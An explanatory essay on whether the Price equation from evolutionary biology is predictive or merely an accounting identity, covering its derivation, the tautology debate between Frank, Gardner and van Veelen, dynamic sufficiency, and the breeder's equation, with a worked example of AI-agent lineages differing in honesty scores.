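# Whether the Price equation predicts anything or is only an accounting identity

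## What does the Price equation say, and why is it always true?

The Price equation is a formula for how the average of a population changes. Take some measurable trait, such as the height of the plants in a field or the size of the firms in an industry, and compare its average at two dates. The equation splits the difference into a part that comes from unequal reproduction (tall plants left more offspring than short ones, or fewer) and a part that comes from offspring differing from their own parents. In its usual form it reads

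w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where z is the trait, w is the number of descendants each member leaves, a bar marks an average and Δ marks a change. Cov and E are short for "covariance" and "expectation", and both turn out to need only school algebra.

The equation holds for any two populations whose members can be matched as parents and descendants. Biologists accept this but disagree about whether the equation is useful. *Foundations of ecological and evolutionary change* (2024) describes one camp that puts the equation at the top of a hierarchy from which the other well-known theorems of evolution follow, and another that considers it trivial and useless without added modelling assumptions. The dispute also matters outside biology, because arguments that market competition will erode the values of AI systems use the same kind of selection reasoning.

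### George Price and the papers of 1970 and 1972

Before George Price (1922–1975) turned to evolution, he worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project and at Bell Laboratories, a science journalist, and a computer developer at IBM (Gardner 2020, *Price's equation made clear*). He left IBM at 44, moved to London in 1967 and soon had a place at the Galton Laboratory of University College, despite having no professional experience in genetics.

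The first paper fills less than two pages of *Nature*. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, presents it as a preliminary communication, which applies to genetics a new mathematical treatment of selection in general. Its main formula gives the change in a gene's frequency as a covariance between how much of the gene each parent carries and how many offspring that parent has, divided by the average number of offspring. That much was not new. Alan Robertson had reached the covariance formula in 1966 and C. C. Li in 1967, as Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, points out. Price's own contribution was the second term, which turns a good approximation into an exact statement. (Anyone who looks up the original should watch the letters: there z stands for the number of offspring, not for the trait.)

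Price (1970) already includes an example beyond genes, in which students' chances of passing a course vary with their IQ. The covariance formula gives the difference in average IQ between those who enrol and those who finish, provided the course doesn't change the students' IQs. If it does, the calculation also needs the second term.

Price's 1972 paper, *Extension of Covariance Selection Mathematics*, generalized the equation from gene frequencies to every kind of selection. In a manuscript published in 1995, two decades after his death, he listed trial-and-error learning, the growth of crystals, and the rise and fall of firms as cases of selection. He hoped for a general theory that would do for selection what Claude Shannon's 1948 work had done for communication.

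Forecasting was never the main selling point. Price wrote in 1970 that recognizing the covariance was "of no advantage for numerical calculation, but of much advantage for evolutionary reasoning", and the 1972 paper has a similar warning. By 1973 some of the enthusiasm had gone. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton, the equation's first important user, that it was less useful than he had thought, since it did not separate the pressure of selection from the properties of the population under selection. (A covariance does run these together. The same number can come from a weak link between trait and reproduction in a very varied population, or from a strong link in a uniform one.)

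### The ingredients

A population, for this purpose, is any collection of things with a number attached to each. The things can be animals, firms, copies of a computer program, or whole groups of these. Give each one a label i, and write:

- qᵢ for the share of the population that carries label i. The shares add up to 1.
- zᵢ for its **trait value**, which can be any number: a height, an honesty score, a 1 for "has the gene" and a 0 for "lacks it".
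- wᵢ for its **fitness**, the number of descendants or copies it leaves in the next period. If i labels a group, wᵢ is the number per member.

Fitness in this sense is a count of offspring made after reproduction, and it doesn't imply vigour or good design. A plant that leaves ten seedlings because a landslide buried its neighbours has a fitness of ten.

The average trait value is z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ, where Σ means "add up over all the labels", and average fitness is w̄ = Σqᵢwᵢ. E( ) stands for the same kind of average, so E(wz) = Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ.

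The **covariance** of fitness and trait value is the average of their products minus the product of their averages:

Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄

The covariance is positive if members with higher fitness tend to have higher trait values, because the large numbers then multiply each other and the average product exceeds the product of the averages. It is negative if members with higher fitness tend to have lower trait values, and zero if every member has the same fitness or the same trait value.

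van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, works through about the smallest possible case. One parent has a gene (trait value 1) and two offspring. The other lacks the gene (trait value 0) and has no offspring. The average product is (2×1 + 0×0)/2 = 1, the product of the averages is 1 × ½, and the covariance is therefore ½. The gene's frequency does indeed rise by ½, from half the population to all of it. Two individuals are a hopeless sample for learning whether the gene helps anyone to reproduce, but the arithmetic is exact all the same. That is because Cov and E, despite their names, make no claim here about probabilities. They summarize a list of numbers.

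Beginners have the most trouble with the prime, which marks the later population even though the labels still belong to the parents. So zᵢ′ is the average trait value among the descendants of i, and qᵢ′ is the share of the later population that descends from i. If a tall plant has short seedlings, the seedlings count under the tall parent's label. The difference between the descendants' average trait value and the parent's is Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ.

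### The derivation

Start with the shares. Label i makes up a share qᵢ of the parents and leaves wᵢ descendants per member, while the population as a whole leaves w̄ per member. Its share of the descendants is therefore

(1) qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ / w̄

The later average is the sum of shares times trait values, as any average is:

(2) z̄′ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′

Put (1) into (2), and write zᵢ′ as zᵢ + Δzᵢ:

(3) z̄′ = Σqᵢ(wᵢ / w̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)

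Multiply both sides by w̄ and open the bracket:

(4) w̄z̄′ = Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ + ΣqᵢwᵢΔzᵢ = E(wz) + E(wΔz)

Subtract w̄z̄ from both sides:

(5) w̄(z̄′ − z̄) = [E(wz) − w̄z̄] + E(wΔz)

The square bracket is the covariance, by definition, and z̄′ − z̄ is Δz̄. So

(6) w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

and that is the whole proof. Biologists call Cov(w, z) the **selection term** and E(wΔz) the **transmission term**. (To get the change in the average itself, divide both by w̄. Some writers, Gardner among them, measure fitness relative to the average, so that w̄ is 1 and drops out.)

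The derivation makes no biological assumptions. Lines (1) and (2) define a share and an average, line (3) substitutes, lines (4) and (5) rearrange, and line (6) names the bracketed term. No step assumes that genes exist, that offspring resemble their parents, that the trait affects reproduction, or that the relation between trait and fitness is linear.

The proof requires at least one member of the first population to leave descendants, since otherwise line (1) divides by zero. It also requires every descendant to have a parent in that population. If a child has two parents, each can be credited with half of the child. Price's convention in 1970 was to treat the trait value of members without children as unchanged, though any value would give the same total because their fitness is zero. An immigrant who descends from nobody in the first population doesn't meet the second requirement, so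 including immigrants means extending the equation.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, notes that the assignment of descendants to ancestors can be entirely arbitrary. Suppose each lamp post in a town is assigned by lottery to a pupil at a nearby school, and a pupil's fitness is the number of lamp posts they receive. The equation still divides the difference between the average height of the pupils and the average height of the lamp posts exactly into a selection term and a transmission term.

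Most of the lamp posts' extra height would go into the transmission term, which includes all change that the selection term leaves out. In a living population, that covers the effects of mutation, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, learning and changes in the environment. Frank also lists lightning strikes.

Two terms are enough, one for changes in shares and one for changes in trait values, because an average is a sum of products, each a share times a trait value, and a product can change only if at least one of its factors changes. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives the equation this way from the product rule of calculus, using the version that holds for changes of any size, and finds the same algebra in other fields. For instance, demographers comparing two countries' death rates ask how much of the gap comes from one country having more old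 people and how much from people of the same age dying at different rates.

### Three lineages of AI agents

Suppose three lineages of AI agents handle customer service, with 100 agents in each. Each lineage has an honesty score between 0 and 1, and over the next period it grows or shrinks by some factor as it gains or loses customers.

| Lineage | Honesty (z) | Growth factor (w) | Agents before | Agents after | w × z |
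|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 0.36 |

Average honesty at the start is 0.60 and average fitness is 1.0. The average of the last column is 1.68/3 = 0.56, so the selection term is 0.56 − (1.0 × 0.60) = −0.04. If every new agent is an exact copy of an old one, all the Δz are zero and so is the transmission term. Average honesty then falls from 0.60 to 0.56 because the mix has shifted towards lineage C, even though no agent has become less honest.

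Now suppose the developers retrain all the agents along the way, which adds 0.05 to every descendant's score. The selection term is still −0.04, because it depends only on the parents' scores and the growth factors. The transmission term is 0.05 × 1.0 = +0.05. Average honesty rises by 0.01, to 0.61, even though selection alone would lower it.

Because the transmission term weights each change by fitness, its size also depends on which lineage is retrained. If retraining adds an extra 0.10 to lineage C alone, the term is (1.2 × 0.10)/3 = +0.04, which cancels selection exactly. If it adds the same 0.10 to lineage A instead, the term is only about +0.027, since fewer agents descend from A, and the average still falls.

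The split also depends on the choice of units. Suppose copying is exact, as before, but we treat the whole market as a single unit with a score of 0.60 and a growth factor of 1.0. The selection term is then zero, because there are no other units growing at different rates, and the entire −0.04 falls in the transmission term. The two splits are consistent. In the 1995 paper, Frank shows that the transmission term of a large unit can itself be split into selection and transmission among the smaller units inside it, and that this can be repeated at lower levels until nothing changes between parent and copy. We therefore can't say how much of the change was due to selection until we specify the units being selected.

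### An equation that cannot fail

An **accounting identity** is an equation that holds whatever the data are, because of how its terms are defined. The best-known one comes from economics. A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) puts US exports (X) in the second quarter of 2018 at $2.57 trillion and imports (M) at $3.12 trillion, which makes net exports −$0.55 trillion. Imports are subtracted because consumption (C), investment (I) and government spending (G) already include spending on foreign goods, so importing less doesn't by itself raise GDP. If a household decides against a foreign car and buys nothing in its place, C and M fall by the same amount and GDP doesn't change. In *Never Reason from an Accounting Identity, Redux*,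 Albrecht (2026) objects to arguments that infer such effects from an identity, including the claim that growth in GDP "depends on only four factors", on the ground that accounting explains nothing by itself.

The Price equation is an identity in the same sense, and both its leading critic and its defenders accept this. Van Veelen, the critic, writes in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* that it holds whatever the parent and offspring generations are. Gardner, a defender, describes it as a mathematical identity that expresses the change between two populations and does not predict it. No observation could count against the equation, because its two sides can fail to match only if someone has made an arithmetic mistake.

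Using the equation also takes more work than calculating the change directly. To find that average honesty fell by 0.04, an observer only has to subtract one average from another. The right-hand side requires much more information: the growth of each lineage and a record of which agents descend from which. With that information, the equation can distinguish between histories that produce the same averages. For example, average honesty would also have fallen from 0.60 to 0.56 if all three lineages had stayed the same size and every agent had lost 0.04 in retraining. The selection term would then be zero and the transmission term −0.04, and a developer who wanted to reverse the fall would presumably look first at retraining.

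But the growth figures and the record of descent already contained all of that information. What can an equation that is true of every pair of populations add to what an observer knows about these two?

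## What do critics mean when they call it a tautology?

Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist, and Roger Highfield, a science writer, would say that the Price equation adds nothing. Their 2011 book *SuperCooperators* calls it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology" and compares its results to rabbits from a magician's hat, in a passage that Frank reprints.

In logic, a tautology is a sentence that is true by its form alone, such as "either it is raining or it isn't". Critics of the Price equation use the word for at least four complaints: that the equation cannot be false, that it only repeats data the user already has, that people mistake it for a model, and that its covariance isn't really a covariance. Someone can accept one of these complaints without accepting the others.

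Frank, a supporter of the equation, called it a mathematical tautology in 1995 and, as far as he knows, was the first to do so. In the same paper he said that it could solve no problems that other methods couldn't.

### Identities are cheap

Defenders sometimes treat the equation's certainty as a point in its favour. van Veelen replies with an identity of his own. Divide the selection term by Planck's constant (a number from quantum physics) and by the number of times Denmark has won the Eurovision Song Contest, and call the result γ. Then

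w̄Δz̄ = γ × (Planck's constant) × (Danish wins) + E(wΔz)

holds for any two populations to which the Price equation applies. It is exactly as general as the original, and γ measures nothing of interest.

Frank agrees that some identities are worthless, but he argues that much of mathematics consists of writing one object in several ways, some of which are valuable. He borrows an example from the mathematician Barry Mazur. The number 1729 can also be written as 1 + 12³ or as 9³ + 10³, and it is the smallest number that is a sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. These descriptions all refer to the same number, but the cubes are not obvious from its digits.

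Frank argues that Price's way of writing the change mainly brings out **invariance**, meaning what stays the same when other things vary. Suppose a type with trait value 1 loses 40 percentage points of population share to a type with trait value 4. The average rises by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. It also rises by 1.2 if the first type loses only 10 points, but to a type with value 13. The amount of selection is the same in both cases, even though the histories differ. Frank admits that this can sound like saying that the outcome is the outcome.

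Frank thinks the equation becomes interesting once it connects selection to other subjects. The part of the change due to selection equals a slope multiplied by the variance of relative fitness. That variance equals Σ(Δqᵢ)²/qᵢ, which is Fisher information up to a scale factor. Fisher information measures how much we can learn from data about an unknown quantity. For the three lineages of AI agents, the variance is about 0.027 and the slope is −1.5, because honesty drops by 0.6 as the growth factor rises by 0.4. Their product is the −0.04 found before. On this reading, a population accumulates information about its environment as the shares of its lineages change. The idea is suggestive, but Frank wrote in 2012 that its full implications remained to be explored, and a critic could fairly ask for that work before accepting it.

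### The footballer's advice

In *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012), van Veelen and three colleagues object that users get nothing out of the Price equation that they didn't put in. They liken it to the Dutch footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win, you have to score one goal more than your opponent, which is always correct but gives no insight.

Gardner thinks the football joke fails as a criticism. A child learning football may well ask how a team wins, and "by scoring more goals than the other team" tells her what she needs to know. In his view, the Price equation likewise defines selection rather than predicting its results. A model with particular assumptions can give an example of selection but can't define it in general, because the concept also applies where those assumptions fail.

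This is a good reply only if biologists were in the child's position rather than the coach's. Gardner offers some evidence that they were. Many people thought competition for scarce resources was part of natural selection itself, perhaps because Darwin got the idea of natural selection from reading Malthus on population. The equation includes no such competition. If an honest lineage of AI agents (honesty score 0.9) doubles while an equally large, less honest one (0.3) triples, neither takes anything from the other, but average honesty still falls from 0.60 to 0.54. Gardner also points out that biologists in the first half of the twentieth century routinely explained traits as being "for the good of the species", which suggests that they didn't understand natural selection well. But this doesn't show that they needed the Price equation to understand it.

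In *The Value of Price*, the philosophers Baravalle, Roffé and colleagues (2024) defend a more modest role for the equation. They conclude that it explains nothing by itself, and compare it to Galileo's kinematics, the part of mechanics that describes how bodies move but not why. Galileo could state how far a ball falls in each second, but explaining what pulls it down required Newton's theory of gravity. Similarly, the equation would describe the change that theories of evolution then have to explain, and would give different branches of biology a common way of writing it down.

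Baravalle and Luque (2023), in *Kinematic and Dynamical Aspects of the Price Equation*, go further and infer that the equation isn't trivial, because it identifies an empirical relation between quantities. That seems too strong. Galileo's law of fall could have been false, and he needed experiments to show that balls don't fall at a constant speed. No experiment could have contradicted the Price equation. It is more like the definition of acceleration as the rate at which velocity changes. No experiment can refute that definition either, but physicists need it because acceleration turned out to be the quantity that forces determine. Whether the selection term is as well chosen depends on what biologists can explain with it.

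In an earlier paper, *The Mirror of Physics* (2021), the philosophers Luque and Baravalle compared the equation to Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. On the view they adopt, that law is itself "almost vacuous", since it does little more than define force until someone adds a specific law, such as the one for gravity or for springs. Physicists used it as a guide to where to look. Luque and Baravalle therefore count the Price equation's lack of empirical content, which van Veelen and Nowak criticize, as a strength.

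### Mistaking it for a model

Nowak and Highfield's main criticism is that the Price equation misleads people into believing they have built a model, which would start from assumptions about how something works and derive what will happen. Both sides keep returning to the example of altruism, behaviour that leaves an animal with fewer offspring of its own and helps others to have more.

Biologists disagreed for decades about why altruism spreads. According to kin selection, it spreads because it helps relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. According to group selection, it spreads because groups with more altruists do better than other groups. Gardner presents the end of this dispute as the Price equation's greatest success. Dividing the total covariance between trait and fitness into the effect of an animal's own trait and the effect of its partners' traits gives kin selection. Dividing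 it into a part between groups and a part within them gives group selection. Since both divisions add up to the same total, he concludes that the argument was largely over nothing.

Van Veelen sees the same episode as an example of the harm. A standard derivation uses the Price equation to show that any group selection model can be recast in terms of inclusive fitness, which also counts an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction. In *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, he and his colleagues instead tested that claim on a simple model, and the claim failed. They add that such results can usually be repaired by adding assumptions or by stating the unstated ones.

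Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, considers Hamilton's rule, which says that altruism spreads if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper. If each act of help does the same good regardless of what others do, the rule always gets the direction of selection right. But the value of helping can depend on how many others help. Suppose that three animals can drive off a predator and two can't. A helper then achieves nothing alone but makes the difference as the third, so there is no single "benefit" to put into the rule. One can still use the change that occurred to calculate a cost and a benefit that make the rule true, but van Veelen objects to treating these numbers as facts about the animals.

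Both sides seem to be partly right. As Gardner says, two ways of dividing the same total must agree on that total. But this agreement is a matter of accounting, and it doesn't show that the costs and benefits in one of the divisions are fixed quantities that anyone could measure in advance.

Frank replies that the equation is only notation. Given the same assumptions, population geneticists will get the same predictions whether they use Price's notation or another, and for many problems he would choose another. He accuses the critics of confusing general theory with concrete models of particular cases. His reply defends the equation, but the critics were complaining about the people using it, and some authors who aren't hostile to the equation share that worry. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, which doesn't dispute that the equation is useful for some purposes,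 also attributes confusion in the field to a failure to distinguish the equation from models.

### A covariance of what?

Van Veelen admits that the remaining complaint sounds pedantic, but it has consequences. He first made it in a 2005 paper, *On the Use of the Price Equation*, which distinguishes questions of probability theory from questions of statistics. Probability theory works out which results to expect from a known process, while statistics tries to infer the process from the results. He thinks the literature on the Price equation confuses the two, and that Price's own 1970 paper switches back and forth between them.

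In probability theory, a covariance belongs to the process. It describes how two uncertain quantities tend to vary together before anyone knows how they will turn out. Cov(w, z) in the Price equation summarizes one transition that has already happened. van Veelen shows the difference with a population of two parents. The parent without a certain gene has 0 or 2 offspring with equal probability. The parent with the gene has 1 or 3, also with equal probability, so the gene is worth one extra offspring on average. There are four equally likely outcomes:

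| Offspring without gene | Offspring with gene | Change in gene's share | Selection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1/2 | +1/4 |
| 0 | 3 | +1/2 | +3/4 |
| 2 | 1 | −1/6 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | +1/10 | +1/4 |

The Price equation holds in every row. In the third row, the selection (covariance) term is negative, although the gene helps its carriers reproduce. An observer who saw only that row and treated the covariance as a property of the gene would wrongly conclude that the gene hinders reproduction.

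Averaging over the rows doesn't make the equation hold in its usual form either. Expected average fitness (3/2) times the expected change (7/30) is 0.35, but the expected selection term is 0.25. If each parent's fitness is divided by the average fitness in the same outcome, the expected change does equal the expected covariance. Gardner sets out a version of this approach. Van Veelen accepts the algebra but sees no use in it, because the slopes calculated from the rescaled fitness no longer have a stable meaning.

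Frank answers that "covariance" has several legitimate uses, and that Price said in 1972 that he meant a measure taken over the whole population, with no sampling involved. Such a measure has no sampling uncertainty.

van Veelen's reply is a thought experiment about two genetic disorders, for which doctors have records of every affected child born in the UK over several years. One disorder affects one birth in a thousand and the other one in a million. The records are complete in both cases. For the common disorder they give a reliable estimate of a newborn's chance of reaching adulthood, and for the rare one, with perhaps a handful of cases, they don't. Complete data on what happened can still be poor evidence about what tends to happen. This seems decisive to me­asure effects by, though it leaves Frank's point standing for anyone who only wants to describe a change that has already occurred.

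By 2020 van Veelen had turned these points into a general argument. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) maintains that the equation's generality deprives its terms of meaning. The terms can be interpreted for some simple linear models, in which fitness rises or falls in a straight line with the trait. But if the user makes no assumption about how fitness depends on the trait, the regression coefficients calculated from the equation have no meaningful interpretation. He blames the failure to notice this for "real damage" to the study of social evolution.

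### "Survival of the fittest"

An older charge of tautology, unrelated to the Price equation, is that "survival of the fittest" means only that survivors survive, because the fittest are defined as those who survive. If that were all there was to natural selection, Darwin's theory would be empty.

Philosophers usually reply that fitness is an organism's tendency to survive and reproduce, given its build and surroundings. A fit organism can therefore leave few offspring through bad luck. Likewise, a plant that leaves ten seedlings because a landslide buried its neighbours isn't fitter than they were. On this definition, the claim that fitter organisms usually leave more offspring has some content.

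This reply doesn't apply to the Price equation, where w is defined as the actual number of descendants, including any due to luck. But the reply isn't needed there, because the equation doesn't state that the fittest survive or that any trait affects reproduction. Natural selection can explain how eyes and wings arose only if inherited differences really do affect reproduction over many generations, and observation could have shown that they don't. A biologist can therefore call the Price equation a tautology without doubting Darwin's theory.

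### Can a necessary truth explain anything?

If the equation is true by definition, can it still explain anything? Two papers from 2011 take opposite sides on a closely related question. In *A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection*, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes three kinds of statement: that one event caused another, that it promoted another, and that it *would* promote another. He agrees with David Hume that only observation can establish the first two. But standard models of natural selection contain statements of the third kind, and Sober argues that these are about causes even though they are mathematical truths, which people can know without observing anything.

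Marc Lange and Alexander Rosenberg objected that not every "would promote" statement is about causes, and that Sober hadn't shown that his examples were both causal and knowable in advance.

Their doubt applies with some force to the Price equation. The statement "if the less honest lineages grow faster and copying is exact, average honesty will fall" is necessarily true. But faster growth among the less honest lineages doesn't seem to cause the fall in the way that a price cut causes a lineage to win customers, because a shift in the mix towards less honest agents is the same thing as a fall in average honesty.

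Not every explanation has to cite causes, though. Because 31 is a prime number, a host can't divide 31 guests equally among several tables without seating each guest alone. That is a necessary truth, and it explains the failure better than facts about the tables would. Similarly, the Price equation, together with the growth figures, can explain how average honesty fell in a market where no agent became less honest. Explaining why the less honest lineages attracted more customers, however, does require causes.

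### What is still in dispute

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both accept the identity and hold that it predicts nothing without further assumptions. They also agree that dynamic sufficiency (having enough information to compute all later steps) is a property of those assumptions, not of the equation. Frank complains that van Veelen and his colleagues cited him as holding the opposite view and then presented his point as their own.

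Van Veelen's criticism is milder than that of Nowak and Highfield, who wrote that "nothing is achieved in reality" with the equation. He accepts that its terms are meaningful when a linear model fits, and in 2024 he published a generalized version for other cases.

They still disagree about whether a general definition of selection was worth having. This is partly a matter of taste, as Frank more or less concedes when he calls the value of a tool partly subjective. They also disagree about the slope of fitness on trait value, which is more than a matter of taste. Gardner holds that this slope, multiplied by the variance of the trait, correctly describes selection however badly a straight line fits the data. Van Veelen accepts the arithmetic but denies that the slope is an estimate of anything when the fit is bad.

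## What must be added before the equation can forecast?

In the earlier example of three lineages of AI agents, if copying is exact, no agent's honesty ever changes. After one period, average honesty has fallen from 0.60 to 0.56. What will it be one period later?

That depends on the buyers. If their preferences stay the same, each lineage keeps its growth factor and the average falls further. But suppose a scandal makes buyers favour honest agents, so that lineage A now grows by a factor of 1.2 and lineage C shrinks by a factor of 0.8:

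| Lineage | Honesty | Agents after one period | After two, factors persist | After two, factors reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 80 | 64 | 96 |
| B | 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 0.3 | 120 | 144 | 96 |
| Average honesty | | 0.560 | 0.522 | 0.600 |

The Price equation for the first period is the same in both cases, with a selection term of −0.04 and a transmission term of zero. The equation for the second period also balances in both cases, with a selection term of about −0.039 in one and +0.039 in the other. But nobody could have calculated those second-period values in advance without knowing what the buyers would do.

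The Price equation alone therefore lacks **dynamic sufficiency**, the information needed to compute all later steps. Karev's *On mathematical theory of selection* says the geneticist Richard Lewontin seems to have been the first to point this out, in 1974.

### The chain of moments

Even if buyers' preferences don't change and every growth factor stays fixed, the numbers in the first step's equation don't determine the second step.

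Another market might have two lineages of equal size, one with an honesty score of 0.65 and a growth factor of 0.2, and the other with a score of 0.55 and a growth factor of 1.8. Average honesty is 0.60, average fitness is 1.0 and the selection term is −0.04, as in the market with three lineages. Average honesty again falls to 0.56. In the next period, however, it falls to 0.551, not to 0.522, because the more honest lineage has almost disappeared by then and the average can't drop below the other lineage's score of 0.55.

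The algebra shows what is missing. With exact copying and fixed growth factors, the covariance in the second period is

Cov′(w, z) = E(w²z)/w̄ − E(w²)E(wz)/w̄²

where all the averages on the right are taken over the original population. The averages of w² and w²z don't appear in the first step's equation. The covariance in the third period requires the averages of w³ and w³z, the one after that requires fourth powers, and so on without end. Statisticians call such averages **moments**. A forecaster could write a separate equation for the change in the covariance, but that equation would contain a higher moment, which would need an equation of its own.

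One common way to stop the chain is to assume that the trait follows a bell curve, since the mean and variance of a bell curve determine all its other moments. This assumption can fail when few genes affect the trait. *Polygenic and monogenic adaptation drive evolutionary rescue* simulated populations that started with the same average genetic value and genetic variance but had different numbers of genes behind the trait. With fewer than about 30 genes, the trait didn't follow a bell curve. The genetic variance in fitness, which determines how fast a population can adapt, then differed more from run to run and had a lopsided distribution.

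### Which assumptions are enough?

Frank says that forecasts are limited by the assumptions supplied, not by the equation itself. Any one-step calculation needs a starting population and rules of change, which in the Price equation are the fitnesses and the differences between parents and descendants. A longer forecast also needs the rules for later steps. Models in population genetics can run for many generations because they start with more assumptions.

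A standard result from population genetics supports him. The change in a gene's frequency due to selection depends on how far the average fitness of its copies exceeds the population's average. Queller (2017) points out in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* that this formula is exact for one generation but contains no information about how the gene's copies will combine with other genes in the next. It can't be used repeatedly either, unless the effects of genes simply add up.

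Karev shows what information would be enough. In the simplest case, every type breeds true and keeps the same fitness. After t periods, a type with fitness w has then multiplied by wᵗ, so the average trait value is

E_t(z) = E₀(zwᵗ) / E₀(wᵗ)

where the subscript 0 marks averages over the starting population. For the three lineages and t = 2, this gives 0.536/1.027 = 0.522, as in the table. After ten periods average honesty would be 0.35, on its way to 0.30. The forecaster can skip all the intermediate covariances.

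Karev's *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* extends the method to fitness that changes over time or depends on the size and make-up of the population, provided the modeller can state the rule. The extended method can handle the reversal of preferences, in which lineages A and C each multiply by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 over the two periods and average honesty returns to 0.600. But the forecaster has to put the reversal into the fitness function before it happens.

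Karev describes this as resolving the problem of dynamic insufficiency, which is fair mathematically. But it requires knowing the whole fitness function and the whole starting distribution, and the results can be very sensitive to the starting distribution. With constant fitnesses, average fitness rises in a straight line if the starting fitnesses follow a gamma distribution and exponentially if they follow a log-normal distribution, though both are lopsided, bell-like curves. If there is a highest possible fitness, the average levels off towards it. Much of the difference comes from a few extremely fit members, which a small sample would probably miss.

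Selection can also stop after one step. In Karev's example of truncation selection, members on one side of a threshold all reproduce equally and those on the other side don't reproduce. If a regulator banned lineage C and the other two grew equally, average honesty would rise from 0.60 to 0.75 and then stay there, so a forecast extrapolated from the first step would be badly wrong.

The method also can't produce a type that was absent at the start, so if a developer launches a fourth lineage halfway through, the forecast becomes obsolete. Karev's theorems don't show how fitness depends on an organism's genes either, and he calls finding this out one of the central problems in biology.

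### The breeder's equation

Biologists studying real animals almost never know the whole fitness function. They usually settle for a forecast one generation ahead, which needs less. The best known is the **breeder's equation**:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the parents' average trait value, weighted by number of offspring, minus the whole population's average. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variance that comes from differences parents pass on. R is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If the sheep in a flock average 30 kg, the ones that breed average 34 kg, and heritability is 0.25, the next generation should average 31 kg.

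Frank and Queller both derive this from the Price equation. For simplicity, measure fitness relative to the average, so that w̄ = 1, and split each animal's trait value into two parts:

z = g + e

Here g is the **breeding value**, the part the animal passes on to its offspring. The rest, e, includes the effects of food, weather and luck. It averages zero across the population and is uncorrelated with g.

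*Assumption 1: offspring differ from their parents only because they don't inherit e.* The average trait value among a parent's offspring is then g, so Δz = g − z = −e. The transmission term becomes −E(we), which equals −Cov(w, e) because e averages zero. Therefore

Δz̄ = Cov(w, g) + Cov(w, e) − Cov(w, e) = Cov(w, g)

This is the **secondary theorem of selection**, Robertson's 1966 result. It depends on assumption 1, so unlike the Price equation it can be false, although some biologists call it the Robertson–Price identity.

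*Assumption 2: the breeding value is related to fitness only through a straight-line effect of the trait.* Write fitness as w = a + bz + ε, where b is a slope and ε is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The assumption is that ε is uncorrelated with g. Then Cov(w, g) = b × Var(g). Since b is Cov(w, z)/Var(z),

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) × Var(g)/Var(z) = S × h²

Assumption 1 rules out a food shortage that stunts all the lambs and mutations that push the trait in one direction. It also rules out changes in a gene's effect as other genes become more or less common.

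Assumption 2, which Queller calls the "separation condition", rules out other links between the genes and reproduction. It fails if the genes that make sheep heavy also make them prone to parasites, or if some sheep had better grazing as lambs, which made them both heavier and more fertile. In the grazing case, the slope b includes the effect of grazing on fertility as well as the effect of weight. Since lambs don't inherit their mother's grazing, the forecast is too high.

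Heywood (2005), in *An Exact Form of the Breeder's Equation*, shows what these assumptions leave out by splitting the Price equation exactly into five parts, one of which is the breeder's equation. Heywood defines heritability slightly differently, as the slope of offspring on parents. Three of the other parts are kinds of biased transmission. The fourth is a spurious response to selection, which arises when parents' fitness is correlated with their offspring's trait in a way that the parents' own trait doesn't predict. Heywood shows that ordinary features of inheritance, such as having two parents, dominant genes and inbreeding, generally make all five parts nonzero. Using the breeder's equation therefore means assuming that the other four are small or cancel out.

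Using it for several generations is riskier, because S and h² would have to stay constant. *Environmental Coupling of Selection and Heritability Limits Evolution* notes that both vary with environmental conditions. Selection also changes breeding values. Recalculating them from theory would require knowing how the genes produce the trait, and Queller says the attraction of the method is that it doesn't require this knowledge.

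### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The trait in the Price equation can also be fitness itself. Putting fitness in the place of z turns Cov(w, g) into the variance of the heritable part of fitness. The result is the **fundamental theorem of natural selection**, which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. In modern terms, selection raises average fitness each generation by a proportion equal to the genetic variance in relative fitness. (The variance in question is "additive": it counts only the effects of genes that parents pass on reliably, not those of lucky combinations.)

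Since a variance can't be negative, the theorem seems to imply that populations always get fitter. Fisher likened it to the second law of thermodynamics. But Price complained of a paradox, that average fitness always tends to increase yet stays roughly the same.

The AI market shows how both can be true. The variance of the growth factors is 0.027, and if the factors persist, average fitness rises from 1.000 to 1.027, as the theorem predicts. If the buyers' preferences reverse, average fitness falls to 0.973. Selection still contributes +0.027, because the mix shifts towards lineages that had been growing quickly, but the change in preferences contributes −0.053.

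Fisher called this second contribution the deterioration of the environment and left it out of the theorem. The theorem therefore assumes nothing false about the environment, but it can be used to forecast total fitness only if the environment stays the same. Queller describes selection as always preparing organisms for past conditions rather than future ones.

Selection itself can cause the deterioration. When females are in excess, mothers who have more sons gain more grandchildren, so selection favours having sons. But as sons become more common, each faces more rivals, and part of the gain disappears. Queller admits that it is "a bit of a cheat" to blame this loss on the environment when selection caused it. Still, the division separates an effect that always has the same sign from effects that can be positive or negative.

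### Farms and laboratories

Since no observation can refute the Price equation, a failed forecast shows instead that at least one of the added assumptions was wrong.

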